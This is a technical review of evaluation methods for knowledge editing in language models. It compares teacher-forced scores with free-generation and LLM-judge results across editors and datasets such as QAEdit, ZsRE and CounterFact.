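Llama-3-8b is a base model, trained to continue text rather than to give a short reply and stop. The judge's instructions are to mark an answer incorrect if it contradicts the target or contains a repeated answer. One sample incorrect answer, to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, gives "Malia and Sasha" four times in a row. An edit can therefore install the new fact and still count as a failure because the model kept generating text after answering.

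FT-M's scores show how often this happens. When the model is given only the question and its output is cut at the target's length, FT-M's exact-match score is 1.000, so every output began with the new object. When the model runs to a natural stop, the judge accepts only 20% of the outputs and rejects the other 80% because of what follows the correct answer.

The instruction to answer the question provides a second piece of evidence. When the output is cut at the target's length, the instruction lowers FT-M's score from 1.000 to 0.751, so the model produces the new object less often. When the output runs until the model stops naturally, the instruction raises the score from 0.202 to 0.528. The instruction can't have improved the model's grasp of the fact, and the drop in the first comparison suggests the reverse. The gain must come from outputs that end sooner or continue more sensibly, and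 Yang and colleagues say that the instruction helps the model to stop.

The way editors train may explain why edited models have trouble stopping after the answer. FT-M computes its loss only on the tokens of the new object, so the model gets no signal that the answer should end there. Many steps of training on the same few tokens may also make the model likely to repeat them immediately. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same lead author, argues that the usual procedure over-optimizes each edit. The paper is mainly concerned with later edits overwriting earlier ones, but over-optimization would also be consistent with the repetition.

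Some of the answers that the judge rejects have problems beyond a failure to stop. "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" is false, and a model that happened to stop at the right moment would know no more about April Fools' Day. Yang and colleagues give examples of the three problems but not their frequencies, so we can't tell from their data how much of the loss is harmless repetition and how much is contradiction. It's also unclear how the judge treated irrelevant text. It was instructed to accept any answer that contains the important information and doesn't contradict the target, and the sentence about Mary Kom arguably meets both conditions.

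#### Is the edit to blame, or the base model?

If the unedited Llama-3-8b also keeps generating text after answers that it knows, the fall in the last step is weak evidence about editing. One could test this by taking questions that the unedited model answers correctly within the target's length, letting it continue to a natural stop, and applying the same judge. Any fall in that score would come from the model itself, and any further fall after an edit would come from the editing method. Yang and colleagues don't report this baseline, but other figures in their paper are relevant to it.

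Before editing, Llama-3-8b failed 10,467 of QAEdit's 19,249 questions and passed the other 8,782, or 46%. If Yang and colleagues used their ordinary protocol to select the questions, as their description suggests, the base model stopped acceptably on at least those 8,782, so it does not always run on past the answer. The selection may also put the editing methods at a disadvantage, because some of the 10,467 could be questions that the model knew but answered with too much text, and editing the fact would not fix that.

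A comparison with a chat model also suggests, though only weakly, that the lack of chat training doesn't explain most of the loss. Developers train chat models to reply and then stop, so if the base model were the main problem, editors should do clearly better on Llama-2-7b-chat. Under the ordinary protocol on QAEdit, the five editors average 0.395 on the chat model and 0.408 on the base model, Llama-3-8b. FT-M and WISE score higher on the chat model, but ROME and MEMIT score lower. The evidence is weak because the two models also differ in age and in what they know.

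Locality helps to show how far the damage spreads. After a ROME edit to Llama-3-8b, 92% of answers to unrelated questions are preserved when the model generates freely and stops naturally. The edit has not broken the model's general ability to finish an answer, so the damage is mostly limited to the edited fact. FT-M preserves only 61%, which suggests wider damage. These scores don't reveal whether the model already gave overlong answers before the edit, because an answer that is equally overlong afterwards counts as preserved.

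Research on code completion has the kind of baseline missing here. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) tests models that fill a gap in a program, and scores each output in full and again after cutting it to the number of lines in the correct answer. For untuned base models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, cutting the output raised exact match by 6.3 and 6.0 points. After the models were fine-tuned on examples that ended exactly where the gap ended, cutting raised it by only 0.7 and 0.4 points. So base models lose marks by failing to stop, and training can remove most of that loss. The numbers don't transfer to questions about facts, but 6 points is far less than the 20 to 61 that edited models lose on average in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

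The evidence suggests that much of the last step comes from models failing to stop, and that the edit causes a good part of that failure. Without the direct baseline, nobody can quantify either share.

#### Whether stopping should count

Yang and colleagues treat stopping as something the editing method should ensure. They say that instructions to the model don't solve the underlying problem, suggest ending the output when the model becomes uncertain about the next token, and name "reliable self-termination" as a goal for future methods. This is reasonable when judging whether an edited model is ready for use, since a model that repeats a name down the page isn't working properly for the user, but less reasonable when judging whether the edit changed the fact.

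They also apply the explanation too widely, attributing the collapse of both GRACE and WISE in their main results mainly to errors that follow a correct answer. The controlled experiment partly supports this for WISE. With the instruction, 48% of its outputs pass when cut off at the target's length, and 11% pass when generation stops naturally. But only 0.3% of GRACE's outputs pass even at the target's length. GRACE gives almost no correct answers that later errors could spoil, so its failure under the ordinary protocol comes from the change of prompt.

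Later papers also use the full-length test but differ in what they measure. *EtCon* (2025) judges the complete output up to the stop token, partly to catch incoherent or irrelevant text, but scores it only as correct or incorrect. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) counts repeated sequences of one to four words or tokens in the output and reports them as a measure of fluency, separately from the success of the edit. A model that has learned the fact therefore still gets credit for it when its output is repetitive.

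A graded scale can separate the cases further. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses an LLM judge to score answers to two-hop questions from 0 to 5. In its examples, an answer that gives the edited fact correctly but then goes off topic without finishing the question scores 3. An answer that gives the edited fact, then retracts it and falls back on the model's original knowledge, scores 0. A test that cut off both answers at the length of the edited fact would give them full marks.

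## Results when edited models answer questions normally

The controlled experiments covered one model and 3,000 questions. The main comparison by Yang and colleagues is much larger, with three models, six editors and three datasets. They scored every edit twice, once with the usual editing test and once under normal answering. In normal answering, the model receives an added instruction and generates freely until it stops naturally, and an LLM judges the answer.

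### QAEdit

ZsRE and CounterFact mostly test edits that install false answers, so a method that scores well on them may not do well at correcting a model's real mistakes. Yang and colleagues built QAEdit to test such corrections. It has 19,249 questions, with 3,610 from Natural Questions (real Google searches), 11,313 from TriviaQA (trivia websites) and 4,326 from SimpleQA (short factual questions curated by OpenAI). Nearly half concern art, culture, history or politics.

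The correct answer to each question is the new object. In one record, the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the new object is Horacio Coppola. GPT-4 extracted the subject of each question, which editors such as ROME need. It also wrote a paraphrase of each question to test generalization, which in this record is "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" Each record also has an unrelated question, drawn at random from ZsRE, to test locality.

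An edit that installs an answer the model already gives would count as a success without changing anything. Yang and colleagues therefore scored each model only on the questions it had answered incorrectly before editing. This left 12,715 questions for Llama-2-7b-chat, 10,213 for Mistral-7b and 10,467 for Llama-3-8b. For ZsRE and CounterFact, they used the established test sets of 10,000 records each.

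### A drop on old and new data alike

Yang and colleagues applied each edit separately to the original model. MEND does not work with Llama-3-8b's architecture, so the table gives the average over the remaining 17 pairs of model and editor.

| Dataset | Reliability: editing test | Reliability: normal answering | Generalization: editing test | Generalization: normal answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
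| ZsRE | 0.956 | 0.438 | 0.792 | 0.400 |
| CounterFact | 0.965 | 0.557 | 0.405 | 0.283 |
| QAEdit | 0.956 | 0.389 | 0.779 | 0.351 |

The editors' poor results on QAEdit do not seem to be mainly due to harder questions. The editing test gives the same average reliability, 0.956, on QAEdit as on ZsRE, and scores also fall on the two older datasets, whose questions editing researchers have always used. Changing the dataset under the same scoring moves average reliability by at most 17 points, while changing the scoring on the same dataset moves it by between 41 and 57 points.

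When edited models answer questions normally, the editing methods score 17 points lower on QAEdit than on CounterFact, perhaps because CounterFact's answers are shorter or because QAEdit excludes questions the model could already answer correctly. Neither explanation affects the comparison between the two scoring methods, because both methods score the same edits.

Reliability falls in all 51 combinations of model, editor and dataset. The drop ranges from 7.5 points (MEMIT on Mistral-7b with CounterFact) to 99 points (GRACE on Llama-3-8b with CounterFact).

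Generalization is less uniform. In five combinations, all on CounterFact, the score is higher under normal answering. ROME's score on Llama-3-8b, for example, rises from 0.422 to 0.491. CounterFact's "paraphrases" add unrelated text before the original prompt, which may lead the model to word its answer differently. An LLM judge can accept a correct answer that starts a word late, while the match ratio gives it little or no credit. This difference would explain the higher scores, although Yang and colleagues don't test it.

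The gap between reliability and generalization is also smaller when models answer normally. Rewording the question lowers scores by an average of 16 points on ZsRE and 18 on QAEdit in the editing test, but by about 4 points on each under normal answering. An edit that still works with an added instruction and free generation usually seems to work on a paraphrased question too.

### Which editors hold up

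The two tests rank the editors very differently. These are the reliability scores on QAEdit:

| Editor | Llama-2-7b-chat: editing test | Llama-2-7b-chat: normal | Mistral-7b: editing test | Mistral-7b: normal | Llama-3-8b: editing test | Llama-3-8b: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 0.611 | 1.000 | 0.562 | 1.000 | 0.560 |
| MEND | 0.942 | 0.333 | 0.903 | 0.544 | – | – |
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 | 0.845 | 0.555 | 0.987 | 0.691 |
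| MEMIT | 0.929 | 0.552 | 0.850 | 0.563 | 0.967 | 0.649 |
| GRACE | 0.983 | 0.012 | 0.991 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.018 |
| WISE | 0.998 | 0.216 | 0.979 | 0.024 | 0.910 | 0.121 |

On Mistral-7b, ROME and MEMIT rank at the bottom on the editing test, and GRACE and WISE rank near the top. When the edited models answer questions normally, ROME, MEMIT and FT-M all score about 56%, while GRACE and WISE score about 2%. Someone who used the editing test to choose between GRACE and ROME would therefore pick GRACE, which almost never works in normal use.

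GRACE's normal reliability is between 0.008 and 0.036 on every model and dataset. On QAEdit, this is probably no better than not editing the model. The unedited model failed all of these questions, so it would score close to zero with the same prompt and greedy decoding.

GRACE scores higher on QAEdit's paraphrases, at 8 to 10%, than on the original questions, even though an edit should work best on the wording that the editor received. This is probably because Yang and colleagues removed every question that the model could answer in its original wording, but kept those it could answer only in another wording. If GRACE's correction doesn't apply to a paraphrase, the model answers as if it were unedited, and is sometimes right. If this is the reason, other editors' generalization scores on QAEdit also include some answers that the model could already give.

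WISE's reliability is below 5% in only two of nine cases, both on Mistral-7b, and reaches 52% on Llama-2-7b-chat with CounterFact. Yang and colleagues overstate WISE's drop when they write that it and GRACE both fall below 5%. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* more accurately describes a severe loss for "some (not all)" editors. ROME on Llama-3-8b, for instance, still gets 88% on CounterFact and 82% on ZsRE when the model answers normally.

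FT-M also has high reliability, but its edits change more unrelated answers. On Llama-3-8b with CounterFact, its normal reliability of 0.916 is the highest of any editor on any dataset, but its locality is only 0.138, so its edits changed most of the answers they should have left alone. ROME's locality in the same test is 0.845. Yang and colleagues call the locality results of single edits "consistently favorable", which is true of most editors but not of FT-M on this model.

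### Where the 38.5% comes from

The paper's abstract compares 38.5% with "~96%". The 38.5% is the average reliability of six editors on QAEdit when the edited Llama-2-7b-chat answers questions normally. In the editing test, the same editors average 96.8% on the same model and questions. The comparison is therefore fair, but it is narrower than it sounds because it covers only one model.

GRACE's score of 1.2% pulls the average down. The other five editors average 46%. Without WISE as well, the remaining four (FT-M, MEND, ROME and MEMIT) average 56% across all three models on questions that the model had got wrong, far below the 90 to 100% they usually score in the editing test. Scores on the same dataset range from 1% to 69% depending on the editor, so no single percentage describes the field well.

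### After 1,000 edits in a row

Someone who maintains a model would make many edits to it over time, so Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit edits in succession to the same model and scored all of them at the end. Average reliability under normal answering was 12.4% on Llama-2-7b-chat, 8.9% on Mistral-7b and 6.5% on Llama-3-8b.

Most of this collapse also shows up in the editing test. ROME on Llama-2-7b-chat scores 0.955 on that test after single edits but 0.114 after 1,000. The two tests disagree most about FT-M and WISE. On Llama-3-8b, FT-M still scores 0.925 in the editing test after 1,000 edits, but only 0.229 when the model answers questions normally.

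The paper's text gives 9.3% as the average for all editors except FT-M, but its table shows that this average includes FT-M. FT-M averages 40.5%, and the other editors average less than 3%.

### How far the results reach

Each score is based on about 10,000 questions, so sampling error is at most about one point, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. It is not yet known whether the gap would appear with other models, prompts and editor settings.

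All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues used only one instruction and one judge. They describe their work as an existence proof rather than an exhaustive assessment, and they left out editors that supply the new fact as text in the prompt. Those editors might do better, because the model can take the new answer from the prompt instead of from its weights.

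The judge probably did not cause the most dramatic result. In the controlled experiment with the instruction, GRACE's match ratio in free generation was only 0.036, and that measure does not use a judge. The middle of the ranking is less certain, because a stricter or more lenient judge could move ROME or FT-M by several points.

Editor settings are a more serious limitation. Yang and colleagues point out in their later work that editing implementations had left the end-of-sequence token, which teaches a model to stop, out of the target answers. Tests of normal answering therefore penalized these editors when the edited models failed to stop, which the editing had not trained them to do.

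### Newer editors

Several groups have since scored newer editors with free generation. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* tests three of them on the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 1,000 ZsRE questions. AlphaEdit extends the ROME and MEMIT approach by restricting each weight change to directions that should not affect stored knowledge. RLEdit trains an auxiliary network to produce weight changes for long sequences of edits, and UltraEdit computes them directly, without a trained network.

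| Editor | Teacher forcing | Exact match, free generation | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 45.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 58.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 56.6% |

The paper labels the teacher-forced column "exact match" too, but the scores in that column almost certainly include partial credit. With 1,000 questions, the share of exact matches must be a multiple of 0.1%, but the paper reports 96.16% for AlphaEdit.

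The gap remains for all three editors, at between 12 and 35 points by the judge's marks, but it is smaller than the average in the 2025 comparison. However, the newer editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit, score only 25 and 23 points higher than the unedited model by the same marks.

The same paper also reports a multiple-choice test in which the model has to choose between its old answer and the new one. The model edited with AlphaEdit picks the new answer 79% of the time, compared with 42% for RLEdit, 37% for UltraEdit and 34% for the unedited model. So even free generation may overstate how well some edits work, although a model can also fail a multiple-choice question because it handles the format badly.

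*EtCon* reports much lower scores. After 1,000 successive ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reliability is 18.7% for AlphaEdit and 16.6% for FT-M. On QAEdit, WISE scores 8.1%, below the unedited model's 12.7%.

Free generation makes the test more realistic, but scores from different papers still aren't comparable. AlphaEdit's reliability on ZsRE is 84% in one paper and 19% in another, though both use the same model, free generation and an LLM judge. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, the same group's follow-up to the 2025 comparison, reports 64.5% after 3,000 edits. Differences in set-up probably explain some of the spread. *EtCon* makes one edit at a time, while *Fine-tuning Done Right* chooses a batch size that suits each editor and adds the end-of-sequence token to every target. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* installs ZsRE's original correct answers, which may be easier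 to teach a model than false ones.

*EtCon* also offers evidence about what failed edits lack. After the edits, it adds a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the model's free-form answers for being correct, consistent and free of surplus text. This raises FT-M from 16.6% to 62.9% and AlphaEdit from 18.7% to 50.4%, but the same training adds only 2.4 points to the unedited model.

The paper concludes that the edits had stored the facts but that the model did not use them when generating. The results would fit equally well if the edits had only made the new answers likely enough to appear occasionally, and later reinforcement learning had then made them more common. Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer that the model produces, and an unedited model hardly ever produces one.

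### Fine-tuning done differently

Yang and colleagues found that FT-M lost many of its edits when they made 1,000 in succession. *Fine-tuning Done Right*, the later paper that most changes the understanding of the 2025 results, traces this loss to the order of training. Editing implementations usually train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move to the next and never return. Ordinary fine-tuning passes over all the facts several times, so later facts can't simply overwrite earlier ones.

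With 1,000 ZsRE edits and free generation, training in the ordinary order instead of one fact at a time raises FT-M's reliability from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral-7b. The end-of-sequence token alone does not seem to explain this gain. In the 2025 paper, FT-M scored 46.5% on Mistral-7b after the same number of ZsRE edits, apparently without the token, so adding the token did not improve reliability on that model when it was trained on one fact at a time.

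The resulting method, LocFT-BF, also trains in small batches and changes only one well-chosen part of the network. After 3,000 edits, its reliability is about 99% on each of three models and three datasets, on average 34 points higher than that of the best competing editor. On 1,000 QAEdit questions, with a different model, it reaches 96.3%. Low scores under normal answering are therefore not inevitable. The 2025 comparison measured, in large part, the quality of particular editors and implementations, which researchers could improve once a stricter test had exposed their weaknesses.

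But the 99% figure measures reliability, and generalization is far lower. On QAEdit, LocFT-BF scores 40.7% on paraphrases. On CounterFact, its generalization falls to 11.8% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although training on prompts with random text in front raises that to 44.9%. The gap between reliability and generalization was small in the 2025 results and is now large, because the editor succeeds almost every time on the question it was trained on.

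The paper also replaces locality with the model's average score on general benchmarks, such as school mathematics and translation. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this average fell only from 57.3 to 57.0 after 3,000 ZsRE edits. A stable average suggests that the edits did little harm to the model's general abilities, but it wouldn't show whether an edit to the Space Needle's location had also changed the model's answers about where other Seattle buildings are. FT-M's poor locality in the 2025 comparison gives some reason to check for such changes.

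Model size appears to matter less than the choice of editor. LocFT-BF's reliability stays between 98.6% and 99.5% on Qwen2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. RLEdit and UltraEdit do worse on the 14-billion-parameter model than on the 7-billion one, so there is no sign that the weaker editors would work better on larger models.

### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Teacher forcing skips this step because the tester supplies the answer tokens straight after the question. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of skipping it on Vision-R1, a reasoning model that takes images as well as text, using 200 test items with one edit each.

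Teacher-forced accuracy was close to 100% for all six editors. Huang and colleagues compared it with "grounded success", which requires the freely generated answer to match the new object and the reasoning to rely on the edited fact. Grounded success was 5.5 to 99 points lower. On LLaVA-1.5, which answers without reasoning first, the gap was always under 23 points.

They identify two problems that an ordinary model wouldn't have to the same degree. Direct fine-tuning, LoRA (which trains small additional matrices) and WISE all broke the model's output format, so none of its outputs had a properly marked section of reasoning followed by an answer. The model's reasoning could also lead it to reject the edit. In one example, the edit identifies a pictured building as Brasenose College, Oxford, but the picture shows the Central Library of Mexico's national university. The model recognizes the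 library in its reasoning and rejects the edited fact.

These gaps are not directly comparable with those for text models. Grounded success counts a correct answer only if the reasoning refers to the edited fact, although people seldom explain how they know something. The 99-point gap also comes from items in which the picture contradicts the edit, which is a good reason for the model's answer to differ from the edited fact. The fact can also survive when the format is lost. With a new photograph of the same subject and no contradiction, fine-tuning still reaches 69% grounded success on Vision-R1.

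The results for GRACE need fewer qualifications. On Qwen2.5-VL, another model that takes images, GRACE has 91.2% grounded success on the original question but 0.2% on a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness with a different kind of model and a different judge.

Not all new work has adopted the stricter test. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure and cites Yang and colleagues for it, but *HoReN* still cuts the output at the target's length.

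## Comparing the probabilities of the new and the old answer

The match ratio, exact match and the LLM judge all score tokens that the edited model predicts. The efficacy score, the usual measure on CounterFact, compares only the probabilities of the new and old answers, so an edited model can pass without stating the new fact.

### The three scores

Meng and colleagues define three scores, each the share of test cases that meet a condition. Each score has a companion magnitude, which is the average difference between the probabilities of the new object, *o\**, and the old object, *o*.

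| Score | Prompt | Condition for success | Companion magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy score (ES) | The editing prompt | P(*o\**) > P(*o*) | Mean of P(*o\**) − P(*o*) |
| Paraphrase score (PS) | A paraphrase of it | P(*o\**) > P(*o*) | Mean of P(*o\**) − P(*o*) |
| Neighbourhood score (NS) | The same relation for a related subject | P(*o*) > P(*o\**) | Mean of P(*o*) − P(*o\**) |

The neighbourhood score reverses the condition because the old object is still the right answer for neighbouring subjects, as "Seattle" is for other Seattle buildings after the Space Needle edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a language model that is not a transformer, uses a slightly more general condition. The related subject's own object, which can differ from the edit's old object, has to stay more probable than the edit's new object.

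Meng and colleagues combine the three scores in a harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS)

S is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to its lowest component. In the original comparison of editors, the fine-tuned GPT-J model reached 100% efficacy but got nearly 90% of the neighbourhood prompts wrong. Even with a perfect paraphrase score, its S could be at most about 25%.

When an object has several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, as it was for "University of Michigan". The tester has to supply the earlier tokens of each object to compute this product, so this comparison also relies on teacher forcing.

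### Why the old object is the yardstick

Meng and colleagues wanted to know whether an editing method could make significant changes. Earlier benchmarks had often tested new answers that were already likely under the unedited model, which made editing look easier than it is. CounterFact uses new objects that are improbable before the edit, so an edit succeeds only if it makes the new object more probable than an answer that used to be more probable.

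Comparing the two probabilities removes most of the credit that an unedited model would get. In the comparison of editors by Liu and colleagues, the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an efficacy of 7.6% on CounterFact, far below the 38.1% it got with partial credit on ZsRE. The model's existing preferences therefore can't explain MEMIT's 97.4% on CounterFact.

Comparing the two probabilities is a strict test only while the old object stays probable. An edit changes both probabilities, and if it makes the old object very improbable, the new one can pass the test while still being improbable itself.

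### A success that the model never states

Suppose an edit to the Space Needle's location has these effects on the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of":

| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paris (new object) | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Seattle (old object) | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| London | 0.01 | 0.25 |

After an edit, a model might give "London" a probability of 0.25, the new answer 0.03 and the old answer 0.02. If no other word has a probability above 0.25, greedy decoding answers "London". The efficacy score still counts the edit as a success because the new answer is more probable than the old one, even though the edit has removed the old fact without installing the new one.

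The efficacy score sets no minimum on the new object's probability, so an edit would count as a success with "Paris" at 0.00003 and "Seattle" at 0.00002. Greedy decoding would start with "Paris" only if it were more probable than every other token, not just "Seattle". For one-token objects, the share of edits after which greedy decoding starts with the new object can therefore be no higher than the efficacy score.

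A model can still give the new answer when another word is more probable than both the new and the old one. If the prompt were "The Space Needle is in" and the most probable next word were "the", the model might continue with "the heart of Paris". Comparing the probabilities of the two answers gives the same result whether the model goes on to say "Paris" or "London", so evaluators have to check the generated text to see which one it says.

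The companion magnitude partly solves this problem. The difference in the example is only 0.01, so a set of such edits would have an efficacy score of 100% and a magnitude of 0.01. Since the difference cannot exceed the new object's probability, a magnitude of 0.9 means the new object has an average probability of at least 0.9. Intermediate values are ambiguous. A magnitude of 0.5 could mean half of the edits worked almost perfectly and the rest had no clear effect, or that all of them worked moderately well.

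A tester who has these probabilities can also apply a stricter check without running the model again, by counting the edits after which the whole new object has a probability above 0.5. The object's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it can exceed 0.5 only if each token's probability does. Each token is then the most probable one at its position, and greedy decoding produces the whole object after the same prompt. The check misses some successes, since a token can rank first with a probability of 0.3, but it never counts an edit after which greedy decoding would produce a different answer.

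Some evidence suggests that the new object's own probability rises and falls with how often edits succeed in generated text. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* puts a distracting sentence, on a topic associated with the old object, before the editing prompt. After MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new object's average probability is 70.6%, and 86.5% of the edits succeed in generated text. When the distracting sentence comes from the user in a chat, the two figures fall to 63.9% and 73.9%.

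### Answers of different lengths

The new and old answers often have different numbers of tokens. Every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a long answer tends to have a lower probability than a short one. A common remedy is to divide the log probability by the number of tokens, but this can change which answer scores higher.

Suppose the new object has two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, and the old object has one token with a probability of 0.05. The new object's total log-probability is ln 0.01 + ln 0.99 = −4.62, which is lower than the old object's ln 0.05 = −3.00, so the edit fails when totals are compared. The new object's average log-probability per token is −4.62 / 2 = −2.31, which is higher than −3.00, so the edit succeeds when averages are compared.

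The average ranks the two answers wrongly here. Greedy decoding can't begin with a token of probability 0.01 when another has probability 0.05, and the new object gets a higher average only because its second token is easy to predict once the tester has supplied the first. Longer names gain even more from averaging. A four-token name whose first token has probability 0.01 and whose other three each have 0.99 gets the same average as a single token with probability 0.31, although the model would almost never begin to write that name.

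The total can be wrong in the other direction. Suppose the new object's three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, and the old object's single token has a probability of 0.35.

| New object's tokens | Old object's token | By the average | By the total | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.99 | 0.05 | Success (−2.31 against −3.00) | Failure (−4.62 against −3.00) | Does not give the new object |
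| 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.35 | Success (−0.41 against −1.05) | Failure (−1.22 against −1.05) | Gives the new object |

In the second row, every token of the new object has a probability above 0.5, so the model writes the whole answer, but the edit still counts as a failure under the total. The upper limit described above therefore applies only to one-token objects.

It is often unclear which version a paper uses. The formulas in Meng and colleagues' paper and the Mamba paper compare plain probabilities, with no correction for length. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* describes the usual metric as a comparison of average cross-entropy per token, which is the negative of the average log-probability and therefore normalizes for length. Liu and colleagues describe both versions, with average token likelihoods in their main text and a product of token probabilities in their appendix. The choice matters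 little when both objects are single words, but it could change many results when they are names of universities.

### How far the comparison and the output disagree

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* scores the same edited models by both the probability comparison and exact match. The experiments apply 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The datasets include a version of CounterFact made for large numbers of edits, and Wiki-Counterfact, which also consists of false facts. The table shows results for three of the nine editors. EMMET is a batch editor related to ROME and MEMIT.

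| Model and dataset | MEMIT: comparison | MEMIT: exact match | AlphaEdit: comparison | AlphaEdit: exact match | EMMET: comparison | EMMET: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CounterFact | 99.6% | 98.2% | 99.4% | 95.6% | 99.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MQuAKE | 99.3% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 91.4% | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Wiki-Counterfact | 94.6% | 77.5% | 92.4% | 65.4% | 92.4% | 65.1% |
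| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CounterFact | 98.0% | 93.4% | 96.4% | 86.0% | 97.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Wiki-Counterfact | 90.1% | 58.0% | 86.7% | 42.0% | 62.6% | 10.8% |

On CounterFact with Llama 3, the comparison gives these editors success rates at most 4 points higher than exact match does, but on Wiki-Counterfact with Qwen2.5 the gap is 32 to 52 points. The paper doesn't explain why the datasets differ so much, but longer answers in Wiki-Counterfact would widen the gap, because exact match requires every token to be right.

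The comparison also hides differences between editors. On Wiki-Counterfact with Llama 3, MEMIT leads AlphaEdit by 2 points on the comparison and by 12 on exact match. When most scores are above 90%, a reader can't see which editor is better at making the model produce the new answer.

ZsRE records in these experiments have no old object, so the paper's "probability-based" scores for ZsRE measure how much of the output matches the target. The paper also gives two comparison scores, 60.5% and 94.9%, for the editor MEMIT-LTI on Qwen2.5 with Wiki-Counterfact. Whichever is right, it is far higher than MEMIT-LTI's exact-match score of 6.4% in the same setting.

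### A damaged model scores about 50%

The largest gaps come from *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, which applies 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It counts an edit as successful in generated text only if the new object appears within 50 tokens and the old one does not appear at all. The table includes the editors MEND and IKE; IKE supplies the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights.

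| | Comparison: efficacy | Comparison: paraphrase | Comparison: locality | Generation: efficacy | Generation: paraphrase | Generation: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | – | 1.3% | 1.4% | 48.1% |
| MEND | 51.5% | 49.3% | 50.1% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| IKE | 68.8% | 72.5% | 80.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 37.7% |

MEND's three comparison scores are all within 2 points of 50%, the score expected by chance. If an edit damages a model so badly that its answers no longer depend on the question, the new object is still more probable than the old one about half the time. The scores for generated text also suggest such damage. The unedited model answers 48.1% of the locality prompts correctly, but after the MEND edits it answers only 1.3% correctly.

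RLEdit shows a similar pattern in Liu and colleagues' comparison of editors. On CounterFact, it scored 57.8% for efficacy, 51.5% for paraphrases and 49.2% for locality, but the model's most probable next token was the same after the edits as before on only 2.6% of unrelated prompts. RLEdit may have failed because Liu and colleagues applied all 2,000 edits at once, whereas its designers meant it for long sequences of edits.

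This damage can even raise the combined score S. In the same comparison, the unedited model scores 7.6%, 10.5% and 89.3%, which gives an S of 12.6%. RLEdit's S is 52.6%, more than four times as high, although the edited model has lost most of its previous behaviour. A comparison score near 50% is therefore a reason to check whether the model still works, especially if locality is also close to 50%.

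IKE's result is harder to explain. Its locality in generated text is 37.7%, so the model still answers many questions correctly. But its efficacy in generated text is below even the unedited model's, which is odd for an editor that puts the new answer in the prompt. The model may mention both objects, which the strict rule counts as a failure, or the experiment may have presented the prompt incorrectly. The paper doesn't investigate the cause. The 68-point gap therefore shows that the two scores can disagree almost completely, but it doesn't show that IKE fails in normal use.

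The same paper reports that EMMET, tested on ZsRE with Llama 3, scores 57.7% on what the paper calls the "previous efficacy" calculation and 0.1% in generated text. With Mistral, the scores are 49.9% and 0.0%. The paper doesn't specify whether the earlier calculation compared two probabilities or counted matching tokens, which is the usual method on ZsRE, so the gap can't be confidently attributed to comparing probabilities.

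MEMIT does well even under the strict rule, succeeding on 90.9% of its edits in generated text with the same model. The size of the gap therefore depends mainly on the editor.

### Prompts with "not"

An edited model can also give the new answer where that answer is wrong. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tests for this with negated prompts. One edit changes the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should answer "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", but not after the same words followed by "not".

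The experiment varies both the edit and the test. The editor receives either a positive statement or its negation, and the tester then uses either a positive or a negated prompt. The score is always the share of cases in which the model gives the new object, so a high score is bad when the edit and the test have opposite meanings. These are the results for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Edit | Test prompt | CounterFact: exact match | CounterFact: comparison | Wiki-Counterfact: exact match | Wiki-Counterfact: comparison |
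|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | 98.2% | 99.6% | 77.5% | 94.6% |
| "is English" | "is not" | 69.4% | 91.4% | 6.2% | 80.3% |
| "is not English" | "is not" | 97.8% | 99.6% | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| "is not English" | "is" | 81.5% | 93.8% | 43.6% | 88.7% |

On CounterFact, the model outputs "English" after "is not" in 69% of cases. In the reverse test, an edit stating that her language is not English makes the model output that it is English in 82% of cases.

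The way these editors work makes this likely. ROME, MEMIT and their successors usually change what the model retrieves at the last token of the subject, here "Darrieux". Words after "Darrieux" can't affect the model's representation of that token, so the edit has the same effect there whether the next words are "is" or "is not". Any difference between the model's answers to the two prompts has to come from later processing.

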